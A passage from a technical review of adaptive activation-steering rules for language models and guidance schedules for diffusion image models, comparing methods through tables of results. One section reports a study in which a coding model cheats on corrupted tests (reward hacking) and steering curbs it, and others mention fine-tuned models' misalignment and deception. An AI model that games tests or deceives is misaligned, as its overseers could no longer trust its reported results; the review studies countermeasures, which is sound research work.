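| Fixed coefficient | 75 | 38 | 78 | 62 |
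| StTP | 77 | 42 | 75 | 62 |
| StMP | 62 | 42 | 71 | 62 |
| Good prompt, no steering | 93 | 93 | 81 | 81 |

In the longer tests, a second copy of the model played the user while the researchers steered the first copy on all tokens. The honesty test had 20 five-turn scenarios, and each turn tested a different part of the failure. The compassion test had 40 ten-turn conversations.

All three methods restored the wanted trait and kept it across the turns. They differed mainly in repetition. Fixed-coefficient steering reused the most sentences and four-word phrases from earlier turns, StMP reused the fewest, and StTP was in between. In the compassion test, the share of repeated phrases within a single reply rose from about 4 to 18 percent by the ninth turn under fixed-coefficient steering, but stayed stable under StMP. The text also became less coherent under fixed-coefficient steering, but not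 under StMP or StTP.

This is good evidence that constant steering can cause more repetition than a threshold rule with a similar effect on behaviour. StMP's advantage is harder to interpret. It also restored the least honesty in single answers, so it may repeat less partly because it steers less. Herbster and colleagues didn't test a prefix or a decaying schedule, either of which might also reduce repetition.

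In the same table, steering only the generated tokens produced between a quarter and a half of the honesty gain that came from steering the prompt as well. This is probably because the hostile instruction stays unchanged in the KV cache, where every new token can attend to it.

Threshold rules add little or no latency. Herbster and colleagues measured 60.9 milliseconds per token without steering and 61.3 with StMP, a difference within measurement noise.

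### When ordinary text falls below the threshold

A line that separates honest from dishonest answers may put ordinary text on the wrong side. This happened with Llama. Tokens from neutral material, such as exam questions, often had projections around or below the honesty threshold, so StTP pushed many of them to its distant target. The result was a large loss of accuracy on MMLU:

| Method | MMLU, honesty steering | MMLU, compassion steering |
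|---|---|---|
| No steering | 82.2% | 82.2% |
| Fixed coefficient | about 69% | about 75% |
| StTP | 65.8% | 78.3% |
| StMP | 78.9% | 82.1% |

With honesty steering, StTP did more damage than pushing every token by a fixed amount. StMP lost only about three points, probably because its push shrinks as a token gets closer to the threshold. StTP did not do this damage on Qwen3.6-27B, so a developer can't assume that a threshold rule that is safe on one model will be safe on another.

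A developer could catch the problem before deployment by running the rule on ordinary text and counting how often it triggers a correction. The same check would be useful for other ways of setting a threshold. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), for example, uses the midpoint between the tails of two distributions, one from coherent descriptions of a concept and one from outputs that act it out.

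### Capping in coding agents

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) come closest to replicating capping on a different problem. Reward hacking is getting credit for a task without doing it as intended. They gave Qwen3.5-27B programming problems with corrupted tests, which a program could pass only by cheating, and let it work for up to 120 turns. They also gave it the original problems to check whether steering harmed its ability to program.

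Their vector points towards cheating, so their cap is an upper limit, and a lower cap is stricter. They applied the cap at one layer, to every token of the model's reasoning.

| Method | Cheated | Submitted honestly | Solved the original problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 27% | 60% | 75% |
| Cap at 0 | 10% | 67% | 75% |
| Cap at −8 | 3% | 72% | 77% |
| Cap at −12 | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Push of −2 at every token | 3% | 80% | 72% |
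| Push of −6 at every token | 0% | 78% | 77% |
| Written rules against cheating | 2% | 78% | 77% |

Capping and weak constant steering both worked. Each percentage comes from 60 runs, so 3 percent is only two runs, and there is too little data to rank the better versions of either method. Written rules did about as well, but a single hostile sentence in the user's message removed most of their effect.

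Meek and colleagues found that a push of −2 reduced cheating just as much as a cap at −8. They had reason to expect capping to do well, because the projection seemed to spike before the model cheated, and a cap cuts off spikes while leaving other tokens alone. But the push lowers a spike by only 2, so the spikes may be more a warning sign than a cause. The vector also partly reflects whether the model is ready to finish. Steering against it makes the model more inclined to submit a failing solution, so some of the drop in cheating may come from the model giving up sooner.

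Lower limits, which Lu and colleagues and Herbster and colleagues use, worked less well. Meek and colleagues built a second vector from moments when the model cited the written rules. Cheating was 10 to 22 percent when they used this vector as a lower limit, but fell to 3 percent when they added it to every token. The lower limits may have been too weak.

The steering settings did not carry over from programming to ordinary written questions. The projections had a different distribution on the written questions, so Meek and colleagues used 91 examples to choose new settings. An agent that switches between code and prose during a single run could face the same problem.

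Coding agents may also drift more than Lu and colleagues' short simulated conversations suggest. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real agent sessions, mostly for software work. They copied the context at different points and asked the copy unrelated questions, such as what its favourite programming language was. As a control, they asked the same questions after meaningless filler of the same length.

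On one session with 9,643 agent steps, 17 of 23 models became less assistant-like by at least 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 3. The shift often appeared by the first measurement and didn't grow steadily. Compaction, in which an agent shortens its history to save space, didn't reliably reverse it. Other sessions and shuffled text from real sessions had similar effects, so the shift may not depend on a particular event.

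Ding and colleagues measured answers instead of activations, and asked about subjects outside the coding task. A model could therefore stay near the Assistant end of the axis while coding and still answer personal questions differently. But if the shift does appear on the axis, it starts early and persists, so a threshold rule might have to act for most of the session.

### When a direction changes its meaning

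Every threshold rule assumes that the direction means the same thing late in the context as it did when researchers chose the threshold. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) give the main reason to doubt this in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They found a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separates true from false answers to yes-or-no questions. They then replayed conversations to the model, including one about whether it was conscious.

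As the conversation went on, false answers about the conversation's subject came to score as more factual than true ones. Scores for answers to general science questions mostly did not reverse. The reversal occurred even though Lampinen and colleagues had trained the direction to withstand a prompt telling the model to answer everything wrongly. In a scripted debate, the representation switched back and forth with the side the model was playing.

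A flip like this could make a threshold rule harmful. Suppose true statements start at a projection of 6 and false ones at 1.5, and the rule steers anything below 4. If the two swap places, the rule leaves the false statements alone and steers the true ones. In separate steering tests, Lampinen and colleagues found that the same intervention had opposite effects at different points in some conversations.

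They tested only a few conversations and did not examine the Assistant Axis. An axis for the model's character might be more stable than one for the truth of particular claims, and Lu and colleagues' replays suggest that the Assistant Axis still works after many turns of drift. But the clearest flips happened during role-play, which is also when capping is most needed.

Fine-tuning could change a direction too, and the evidence is mixed. Herbster and colleagues took their honesty vector from the original Llama model and used it on a copy fine-tuned on risky financial data. On MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, the copy's honesty score rose from 46.2 percent to 79.4 percent with StTP and 74.6 percent with StMP. The vector also reduced deception in the game Among Us. But steering only partly reversed the copy's broader misalignment, cutting its rate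 of misaligned answers from 40.7 percent to between 20 and 25 percent.

Capping did worse in preliminary tests described in a proposal on the funding site Manifund, *assistant axis detection of persona drift in conditionally misaligned models*. Even the most aggressive capping settings did not reliably remove misalignment from fine-tuned versions of Qwen 3 32B, or from the original model when it was given a prewritten misaligned opening. The researchers aren't confident that capping is at fault, since both the axis and the thresholds came from the original model. The tests are unpublished, and I would treat them as a reason to run a proper experiment rather than as a failed replication.

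### Corrections that never stop

A threshold rule reduces the amount of steering only if the projection stays within the allowed range for much of the output. Suppose a hostile prompt holds the projection at 1.5. With a threshold of 4, capping adds 2.5 to the projection at every token, which is the same as constant steering at a strength of 2.5.

The corrections can shrink if earlier ones keep later tokens in range by changing the text or the cache. That may be difficult at late layers. Sun and colleagues found that a Llama model's own processing undid repeated pushes there, and Lu and colleagues had to cap 8 or 16 neighbouring layers at similar depths. Later layers may be undoing each correction.

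Herbster and colleagues' longer tests are more encouraging. Under StTP and StMP, the average projection of the replies stayed far below its level under fixed-coefficient steering and moved towards a normally prompted model's level over the turns. So the corrections don't seem to have built up, although we can't tell from an average how many tokens the rules changed.

A developer could check whether the trigger saves much steering by recording the share of tokens corrected and the average size of the correction. If corrections come in bursts after particular messages, the trigger is saving a lot of steering. If the rule acts on nearly every token from the first turn, the cause is probably something permanent in the context, and it may be better to address that directly. Ding and colleagues restored the usual assistant manner in nearly all the models they tested by inserting one short exchange,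 and the effect showed no sign of wearing off during the test. Placebo messages also had some effect, so the interruption itself may explain part of the result.

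## Setting the strength afresh at each token

Other rules compute the strength from a richer signal than a single projection, such as the model's next prediction or a classifier's estimate that the text is going wrong. Researchers call all of these rules adaptive, but some set the strength once, from the prompt, while others recompute it at every token or every layer. This matters a lot in a long answer, because a strength set from the prompt can't respond to what the model writes later.

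### How much a push would change the next word

Scalena, Sarti and Nissim (2024), in *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition*, set the strength by testing how much steering would change the next prediction. If the text already shows the wanted behaviour, steering changes little and the method barely steers. At each token, it works as follows:

1. Predict the next token without steering, then again with a probe push at strength 2.
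2. From each prediction, take the most likely tokens that together reach a set probability, such as 50 percent, and pool the two lists.
3. Rescale both predictions to the pooled list and compute their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are.
4. Steer with that divergence as the strength, up to a maximum of 2.

With p for the unsteered probabilities and q for the probabilities under the probe push, the rule is

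α_t = min(Σ p × ln(p/q), 2)

Suppose a model is answering an English question about deserts while being steered towards Italian, and only two words are possible at each point:

| Position | Unsteered | With the probe push | Pooled list | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First word | "Two" 90%, "Due" 10% | "Two" 10%, "Due" 90% | Both words | 1.76 |
| Later word | "deserto" 95%, "desert" 5% | "deserto" 99%, "desert" 1% | "deserto" | 0 |

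For the first word, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(9) + 0.1 × ln(1/9) = 1.76. Later, the same word ranks first in both predictions, so the pooled list has only one entry and the strength is zero.

In tests on Mistral 7B, the strength usually fell sharply after the first few tokens. Language steering weakened once the model had written a few complete words in the new language. The rule does not require the strength to fall over time, so this pattern supports early steering.

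However, steering only the first token was usually not enough. In one example, it made the model write "Due", Italian for "two", but the model then continued in English, producing "Due to the arid climate". The model can keep writing in a language without further steering only once the text so far makes clear which language it is in.

Among the simple schedules, linear decay kept the text more fluent than constant steering at the same peak strength. When Scalena and colleagues steered two properties at once, such as language and informality, their adaptive rule gave the best trade-off between control and fluency in most cases, though they tested only one model.

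The rule can fail because divergence measures the size of a change, not whether the change is good. If the probe push would wreck the text, the divergence is large and the rule steers at full strength. The pooled list can also hide a useful change. For example, the strength stays at zero even if steering would raise "deserto" from 60 to 90 percent, so random sampling would still pick the English word 40 percent of the time.

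### Reading the activations

Using activations as the signal takes less compute, because the model produces them anyway. ACT, an early example from 2024, uses clustering to build several truthfulness classifiers and steering vectors, and adapts the steering strength. *Steering When Necessary* (Cheng, Gan and colleagues, 2025) lists a score of 28.8 percent for ACT on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a test based on common misconceptions. The unsteered model scored 33.4 percent. The paper lists no open-ended score for ACT, so this is weak evidence against the method.

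Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering (DSAS), the method of Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, puts a gate on each steered layer. The gate is a classifier that estimates how likely the activation h_t is to come from unwanted text:

g_t = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ·h_t + b))

When the underlying method adds a vector, the strength becomes α_t = λ × g_t, where λ is the overall strength and g_t is the gate's output for token t. With λ = 2, the strength is 1.8 for a token with a gate output of 0.9 and 0.1 for a token with an output of 0.05. If the classifier is useless and gives 0.5 for every token, the method becomes constant steering.

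The researchers trained the gates on 32 toxic and 32 neutral sentences. They averaged the activations over each sentence because individual words weren't labelled for toxicity, but the trained gates score single tokens.

Their comparison comes closest to testing the methods at equal capability. For each method, they chose the strength that reduced toxicity most while raising perplexity on Wikipedia by at most 5 percent and lowering MMLU accuracy by at most 3 percent. LinEAS, one of the methods they gated, learns a map from unwanted to wanted activations. CAST decides once per input whether to steer.

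| Toxicity of completions | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5% | 18.5% | 29.4% |
| CAA, constant | 13.7% | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| CAA, gated | 8.6% | 3.5% | 9.8% |
| LinEAS, constant | 9.8% | 6.5% | 15.6% |
| LinEAS, gated | 4.0% | 2.3% | 12.8% |
| CAST | 11.5% | 14.1% | 11.1% |

Gating helped in all six comparisons here, and in three more with another steering method. But Wikipedia and MMLU contain little toxic text, so a good gate stays off for most of both capability tests. The results therefore show that gating protects ordinary inputs, but not whether completions stay fluent when the gate is on.

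In-Distribution Steering (IDS) starts from examples that already show the wanted behaviour. Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, measure how far an activation lies from the centre of those examples, scaling each direction by how much the examples vary along it. They then use the largest push that keeps the activation within the range of 95 percent of the examples:

α_t = the largest α for which distance(h_t + αv) ≤ ε

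This is a quadratic equation in α, so the program can solve it directly. If no push reaches the range, the method uses the one that gets closest. Suppose the good examples centre on (5, 0), vary equally in both directions, and have a limit of ε = 2, and that v = (1, 0):

| Activation before | Strength | Activation after |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 6 | (7, 0) |
| (1, 1) | 5.7 | (6.7, 1) |
| (1, 3) | 4 | (5, 3) |
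| (5, 0) | 2 | (7, 0) |
| (8, 0) | −1 | (7, 0) |

An activation that is unusual in some other direction gets a smaller push, and one that has gone too far gets pulled back. But the activation at (5, 0) still gets a push of 2, even though it is already perfectly typical, because the rule always pushes toward the far edge of the range. Steering therefore continues even when the text is on target.

Vogels and colleagues compared IDS with constant steering on three open-ended tests and six models. The next table shows averages over the models. Control is the share of unaligned answers that steering corrected, and the score is negative when steering spoiled aligned answers.

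| Method | Refusal: control | Refusal: perplexity | Other two tests: control | Other two tests: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDS | 0.86 | 5.8 | 0.39 | 4.2 |
| Constant, strength 1 | 0.84 | 5.1 | 0.05 | 3.9 |
| Constant, strength 1.5 | 0.66 | 5.9 | 0.07 | 3.9 |

On refusal, constant steering at strength 1 did about as well as IDS and kept the text more fluent. IDS did clearly better on the other two tests, but it also steered much harder there. On Gemma 2 2B, its average strength was 1.5 times that of constant steering on refusal, and 2.6 and 4.1 times on the other two. Nobody tested constant steering at those higher strengths, so IDS may win by finding a suitable overall strength for each task rather than by varying it from token to token. That would still be useful, since IDS used the same settings for every test.

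The same experiments included a version of MERA that applies a capping rule with a threshold calibrated on text-message spam. On refusal, one model's perplexity reached 27.5 under MERA, a kind of collapse that IDS avoided.

### One decision for the whole prompt

In *Chain of Risk*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) steered models that reason at length before they answer. They first scored the reasoning and the answers of 15 models on 20 safety principles, such as privacy and child safety. In every model, the reasoning was on average slightly less safe than the answer. Some models worked through harmful details and then refused, which a test of final answers alone would miss.

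Their method, adaptive multi-principle steering, has a separate vector for each principle. The vector v_k points from the average activation for unsafe outputs to the average for safe ones. The method adds v_k only if the current activation is closer to the unsafe average:

h′ = h + α × (sum of v_k over the principles where h is closer to unsafe than to safe)

A prompt that looks unsafe for privacy and fraud but not for the other 18 principles gets two vectors. On 2,000 new prompts, the number of unsafe outputs fell for all three models tested:

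| Model | Unsafe reasoning | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 551 → 390 | 587 → 489 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 354 → 197 | 360 → 203 |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 237 → 54 | 212 → 161 |

The 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model kept 97.7 percent of its average accuracy on three general tests. MiMo lost more.

Li and colleagues judge the whole output, but they apply their rule only once, before the model generates its first token. The rule uses the average activation over the first eight tokens of the prompt. Those activations depend only on the text up to that point, so a harmful request later in the prompt can't affect the result.

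The push also comes after the last layer, so no later layer can store keys and values altered by it. If the program works as described, the push can affect the rest of the output only by changing the first token. The adaptive rule therefore has the same timing as steering a one-token prefix, and its success fits the earlier evidence that the opening word can redirect a whole line of reasoning.

Choosing among the principles seemed to help. With all 20 vectors always on, the unsafe rate fell by only 5 percentage points instead of 45 for the smaller DeepSeek model, and by 25 instead of 40 for the larger. But adding all 20 vectors also makes the total steering stronger, and raising α from 2 to 2.5 had already reduced the gain. To show that the selection itself matters, the test would need to compare the two methods at equal total strength.

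### Spreading a correction across layers

In *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) adapt the strength from layer to layer within each forward pass. They use the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard control engineering method for keeping a system near a target without using too much force, and treat the layers as time steps.

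The method approximates each layer by a matrix that describes how a small change in its input changes its output. It then works backwards from the last layer to find the pushes that minimise a weighted sum of squared errors and squared pushes. If a layer doubles any change along the steering direction, for example, a push of 1 before it does the work of a push of 2 after it. The resulting rule at layer k is

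push_k = (target_k − v_k·h_k) × K_k v_k

The term in brackets is the gap between the target and the measured projection. The matrix K_k converts that gap into a push, taking the remaining layers into account. Suppose the target is 6 at two successive layers and K_k halves the gap. If the projection at the first layer is 2, the push is 2. If the projection at the next layer is 5, the push there is 0.5, and if it has overshot to 7, the push is −0.5.

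Recomputing the matrices for every token would be slow, so Skifstad and colleagues compute K_k once and reuse it. This works to the extent that a layer responds similarly to small changes across different texts. In Gemma 2 2B, they measured this similarity at about 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1 in the early and late layers, and lower in the middle ones.

The plan covers only one forward pass. At the next token, the method measures the activations again and applies the same formula, without accounting for how a push will affect later text.

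On Llama 3 8B, toxic continuations fell from 5.14 to 0.12 percent. A simpler feedback controller with the same targets reached 0.66 percent at similar perplexity (8.1 versus 8.4), which suggests planning across layers helps.

Other gains came with larger losses in fluency or accuracy. On Gemma 2 2B, toxicity fell to 0.18 percent, compared with 0.50 percent for the best competing method, but perplexity was 12.3 instead of 8.7. On Qwen 2.5 32B, the combined score for truthful and informative answers rose from 55 to 85 percent, while MMLU accuracy fell from 83 to 75 percent. The researchers tuned every method mainly for control, so these comparisons are not at equal capability.

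### Rejecting a push before the word is written

A large change in the predictions can also be a warning. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, treat it that way in their method, DIRECTER. It strengthens an instruction by multiplying the instruction's cached keys by 100, at first in every layer. It keeps the push only if the unsteered model finds the result plausible:

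p(steered model's top token) ≥ 0.5 × p(unsteered model's top token)

Both probabilities come from the unsteered prediction. If the test fails, DIRECTER halves the number of steered layers, dropping those with the least influence, and tries again. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 32 layers, so DIRECTER steers 32 layers, then 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. If every attempt fails, the model outputs the token it would have chosen without steering.

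In the earlier example, the unsteered model gave "Two" a probability of 90 percent and "Due" 10 percent. DIRECTER would reject "Due" because it needs at least 45 percent, while Dynamic Activation Composition would steer at nearly full strength. DIRECTER is therefore suited to choosing between similarly likely tokens in favour of an instruction that the model already tends to follow, while Dynamic Activation Composition can bring out a behaviour that the model would otherwise rarely show.

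On Llama 3.1 8B, DIRECTER raised the average score on three instruction-following benchmarks from 70.0 to 76.5 percent. One benchmark combined maths problems with a required format:

| Method | Correct format | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 79.2% | 82.7% |
| PASTA, constant and tuned | 98.9% | 62.7% |
| DIRECTER | 99.1% | 86.9% |
| Worked examples in the prompt | 98.9% | 87.1% |

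PASTA reduces attention to everything except the instruction, and the model's maths suffered. DIRECTER avoided that loss, but so did worked examples.

Kang and Kim also ran DIRECTER with a fixed number of layers, and the adaptive version beat every fixed one. This is direct evidence for adapting at each token, since the type of push was the same. But the fixed versions also multiplied the keys by 100, so a gentler constant setting might have done better.

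### Going back after a mistake

A detector that reads the model's own text can detect a mistake only after it has begun. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of the United States and has written "The capital is New". Stronger steering from that point affects only the words that follow, and the most likely next word is "York". "New" stays in the text and in the KV cache, so steering has to work against both. Strong enough steering might force a retraction, but it would also do more damage. Deleting "New" also removes its cached states, and moderate steering may then be enough to produce "Washington".

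Cheng and colleagues built this into Flexible Activation Steering with Backtracking (FASB). After each token, it averages the verdicts of classifiers on 24 attention heads to get a probability p that the answer has deviated from the truth. If p exceeds a threshold β, usually 0.4 or 0.5, the program deletes the last ten tokens and writes them again with steering at strength

r = α × p

FASB checks every token but sets the strength only once, at the first detection, and keeps it for the rest of the answer. The scores below are for Llama 2 7B on open-ended TruthfulQA questions. Each score is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones.

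| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| No steering | 66.5 |
| Constant steering of every answer | 76.1 |
| Strength set from the question alone | 72.6 |
| Detection without going back | 62.1 |
| FASB, going back ten tokens | 80.6 |
| Going back to the beginning | 81.6 |
| Finishing the answer, then rewriting it all | 82.0 |
| FASB with the same strength for all flagged answers | 82.1 |

Going back added 18 points, while adapting the strength added nothing on these questions but helped on the multiple-choice version. FASB also in effect often restarts the answer. With a threshold of 0.4, three quarters of detections came within the first ten tokens, where going back ten tokens deletes most or all of the answer so far.

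Detection without going back scored 62.1, below the 66.5 for no steering, but this may not mean that late steering is harmful. With a threshold of 0.9, FASB should leave nearly every answer alone and score about 66.5, but it scored 54.9 because far fewer answers counted as informative. Something other than steering apparently lowers the scores of this setup. The gain from going back doesn't depend on the unsteered score.

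The detector may have contributed little. With the threshold at zero, which flags every answer at the first check, the score was still 78.2. Most of the improvement over the unsteered model came from steering nearly the whole answer, and selecting which answers to steer added about two points.

Going back also works only on text that nobody has used yet. A chatbot would have to delay showing the user its last ten tokens, and deleting the text of a tool call doesn't undo the call.

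### Cost, false alarms and delay

The rules differ in how often they set the strength and in what that costs:

| Rule | Signal | When it sets the strength | Extra work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-principle steering | Distance to safe and unsafe averages | Once per prompt | 20 comparisons |
| FASB | Classifiers on attention heads | Once per answer, at the first detection | Ten rewritten tokens |
| Dynamic Activation Composition | Change in predictions | At every token | About two more forward passes per token |
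| DIRECTER | Plausibility of the steered token | At every token | 16% lower throughput |
| DSAS | Classifier on activations | At every layer and token | One small calculation per layer |
| IDS | Distance from good examples | At every layer and token | One small calculation per layer |
| Linear-quadratic control | Gap between projection and target | At every layer and token | One small calculation per layer |

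Dynamic Activation Composition needs one pass without steering, one with the probe push and one with the chosen strength. Each additional property requires another probe pass. DIRECTER avoids most of this extra computation by skipping the steered pass when the unsteered model's second choice is less than half as likely as its first, because only the first choice could then pass the test.

False alarms become a bigger problem as outputs get longer. If a detector wrongly flags one token in a thousand, independently each time, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 5 percent in a 50-token answer and 63 percent in a 1,000-token answer. A false alarm makes DSAS steer once unnecessarily, but it makes FASB steer for the rest of the answer. A threshold that works on short answers could therefore turn FASB into constant steering on long ones.

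A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection. When Cheng and colleagues raised the threshold from 0.4 to 0.6, the share of detections in the first ten tokens fell from 75 to 6 percent, and most came after the twentieth. By then, going back ten tokens may not remove the start of the mistake. The score fell from 80.6 to 63.3.

### Does adapting beat a simple schedule?

DSAS gives the best evidence that an adaptive rule can beat constant steering at equal capability, at least when most inputs need no steering. The evidence is weaker that adaptive rules beat simpler schedules, which fade or stop the steering. Scalena and colleagues compared their rule with linear decay and one-token steering, but only on one model. Zhu and Zhu found that adaptive rules did not consistently beat steering only a short prefix on both control and capability.

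An adaptive rule can do well because it responds to the particular text, or simply because it arrives at a good average schedule, such as strong steering for five tokens and little afterwards. To tell which, a researcher could record the strength the rule chose at each position, average it over many answers, and apply that fixed curve to new ones. The total amount of steering and its timing would then match on average, so any remaining advantage of the adaptive rule would have to come from responding to the text. If the fixed curve did just as well, a developer could use it without the detector or the extra passes.

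## Guidance schedules in diffusion models

Few steering experiments compare schedules at the same total strength. Research on diffusion models often does, because a guidance schedule is easy to rescale so that its average matches a constant weight. Image generation is therefore a good setting for studying when steering should be strongest, even though denoising steps are very different from tokens.

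### From noise to an image

To train a diffusion model, researchers mix real images with random noise, and a network learns to separate the two. In one common version, the mixture at noise level t is

x_t = (1 − t) × image + t × noise

At t = 0.9, the image makes up only a tenth of the mixture. To generate a new image, the program starts from pure noise at t = 1. It uses the network to estimate the clean image, moves the mixture a little towards that estimate, and repeats this at lower noise levels until t reaches 0. This usually takes between ten and a hundred steps, and the early steps have the most noise.

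When noise hides almost everything, the network's best estimate is close to an average of all the images that fit the prompt. For "a dog on a beach", that might be a brown smudge on a pale background. Later estimates fix the layout, then the particular dog, and finally the texture of its fur. *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design* (Jiang and Ma, 2026) describes the same order, with the noisiest steps mainly setting the layout and colours and the last steps refining the details.

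### A weight for each step

In the guidance formula, the weight γ multiplies the difference between the conditional and unconditional predictions. A schedule replaces γ with γ_t, which changes from step to step. Diffusion papers usually write γ_t as w(t) or ω(t). As before, a weight of 1 adds no guidance.

A higher weight makes images sharper and closer to the prompt. It also makes them more alike, and very high weights give them garish colours. Researchers track this trade-off with several automatic scores:

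- Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the statistics of generated and real images. It gets worse both when images look wrong and when they vary too little, and lower is better.
- CLIP score measures how well an image matches its prompt.
- ImageReward comes from a model trained on human preferences between images.

FID also depends on the number of images and the comparison set, so its values are comparable only within one experiment.

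### The first schedules

In 2023, the image generator MUSE increased guidance linearly so that its early choices would be freer. Stable Video Diffusion adopted the idea. But Wang, Dufour and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Analysis of Classifier-Free Guidance Weight Schedulers* that nobody had tested such schedules systematically.

In *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality in Diffusion Models*, Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues (2024) proposed switching guidance off at the highest and lowest noise levels. Chen, Xu and Bu (2026) compared this with constant guidance in *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization*, using EDM2-S, a model that generates images from class labels. The best FID was 4.81 with the interval and 5.27 with constant guidance. The best guidance weight was also higher with the interval, at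 2.1 compared with 1.4, so restricting guidance to part of the process allowed it to be stronger there.

Wang and colleagues first tested which steps need guidance. They took a small model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes, and split its denoising process into 20 equal intervals. They removed guidance from one interval at a time and generated 50,000 images for each version. Removing early guidance improved FID, while removing late guidance made it much worse. In further tests, keeping a little guidance worked better than removing it completely.

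They then compared six schedules, scaled to give the same total guidance. Rising schedules clearly beat constant guidance, which clearly beat falling ones. A schedule that peaked in the middle and one that dipped there both performed about as well as constant guidance. Rising schedules also did best on two text-to-image models, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the larger Stable Diffusion XL. Setting a minimum weight could improve a rising schedule further, but the best minimum differed between models and tasks.

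Wang and colleagues suggest that early guidance conflicts with the rest of the denoising process. The two pushed in opposing directions about half the time under constant guidance, and less often under a rising schedule. The rate under constant guidance is weak evidence of a conflict, since two unrelated directions would also oppose each other about half the time.

### What guidance does early, midway and late

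*Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (Jin, Shi and Gu, 2025) explains the loss of diversity by dividing sampling into three stages. The paper allows a prompt to describe several kinds of image, such as bathrooms with and without windows, and models each kind as a bell curve around its own average. Earlier theories mostly assumed that a prompt describes a single kind.

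In the early stage, guidance pulls every image towards an exaggerated version of the average image for the prompt. Suppose two kinds of image fit a prompt, a common kind at +1 (70 percent) and a rarer kind at −1 (30 percent), on a scale where the average of all images is 0. While the image is still almost pure noise, the conditional estimate is the weighted average of the two kinds, 0.4, and the unconditional estimate is 0. Sampling without guidance therefore moves towards 0.4. With a guidance weight of 5, sampling moves towards 5 × 0.4 = 2, which is beyond even the common kind.

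In the middle stage, the images separate into different kinds. Jin and colleagues prove, for two kinds, that images in a certain region become the rarer kind whatever the guidance weight. Guidance at this stage therefore doesn't eliminate the rarer kind. Strong guidance earlier makes it less common, because few images then reach that region.

In the late stage, guidance draws images of the same kind together. For a kind that varies half as much as images in general, the equations of Jin and colleagues imply that ordinary sampling from t = 0.5 to the end preserves 89 percent of the distance between two images, while guidance with a weight of 5 preserves only 14 percent. Guided images look cleaner and more typical but vary less in details such as pose and texture.

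Jin and colleagues tested the effect of early guidance on Stable Diffusion 3.5 by switching between weights of 3 and 9 after a fifth of the steps. For the prompt "A view of a bathroom that is clean", constant guidance and strong early guidance both produced mostly cool-toned rooms with large windows. Weak early guidance produced more varied layouts and colours.

In a test of the late stage, two images started from the same noise, were changed slightly after a fifth of the steps, and were compared at the end. The mean squared difference between them was 0.0103 with a constant weight of 3, and 0.0025 with a schedule that went from 3 to 1 and then to 5, which also averaged 3. This fits the theory, but it is a single illustrated example, and it doesn't isolate the effect of late guidance because the middle weights also differed.

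They conclude that guidance should be weak at first, strongest in the middle and weak again at the end. Their own schedule rises and falls in straight lines. They compared it with constant guidance, a limited interval and β-CFG, which follows a smooth bump, using ten steps and the same average weight:

| Schedule | ImageReward, weight 3 | ImageReward, weight 9 | FID, weight 3 | FID, weight 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
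| Constant | 0.89 | 0.22 | 28.3 | 39.0 |
| Limited interval | 0.60 | 0.72 | 30.5 | 28.4 |
| β-CFG | 0.71 | 0.79 | 28.7 | 32.2 |
| Straight rise and fall | 0.86 | 0.93 | 27.9 | 30.3 |

The rise-and-fall schedule makes a large difference at weight 9, where constant guidance breaks down. But a developer who uses constant guidance can choose a lower weight. With each schedule at its best tested weight, the rise-and-fall schedule improves ImageReward from 0.89 to 0.95 and FID from 28.3 to 27.7. These gains are modest, so much of the advantage at weight 9 comes from the schedule still working at a weight that is too strong for constant guidance.

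Jin and colleagues also moved the peak while keeping the average weight at 7:

| Peak, as a share of the steps | ImageReward | FID | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.752 | 31.7 | 1.221 |
| 40% | 0.940 | 28.8 | 1.231 |
| 60% | 0.935 | 27.7 | 1.196 |
| 80% | 0.896 | 27.1 | 1.162 |

Diversity is the average difference between images the model made from the same prompt. It was highest when guidance peaked at 40 percent, while FID kept improving as the peak moved later.

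### Why a constant weight has an uneven effect

Jiang and Ma ask which images a guided model produces overall. Their answer is a formula that adds up the influence of guidance along the whole path from noise to image. In simplified form, the probability of a finished image is proportional to

(its probability without guidance) × exp(−½ × sum over time of β(t) × (γ_t − 1) × D(t))

Here β(t) is the rate at which the training process adds noise at time t, and D(t) depends on how the conditional and unconditional predictions differ along the image's path. In the standard noise schedule, β rises from 0.1 at the clean end to 20 at the noisy end. Sampling starts at the noisy end, so if γ_t is constant, the factor β(t) × (γ_t − 1) is about 200 times larger at the start of sampling than at the end.

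The ratio of the actual effects differs from 200 because D(t) also changes over time. When the sample is almost pure noise, the prompt barely affects the prediction, so D(t) should be small where β(t) is largest. Jiang and Ma acknowledge that their schedule doesn't account for D(t). Their formula shows that the effect of a constant weight can vary over time, but experiments are needed to measure how much.

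Their remedy, Distribution-Guided CFG, sets

γ_t − 1 ∝ (1 − ᾱ_t) × √ᾱ_t / β(t)

where √ᾱ_t is the share of the original image signal left at time t. Each factor has a separate purpose:

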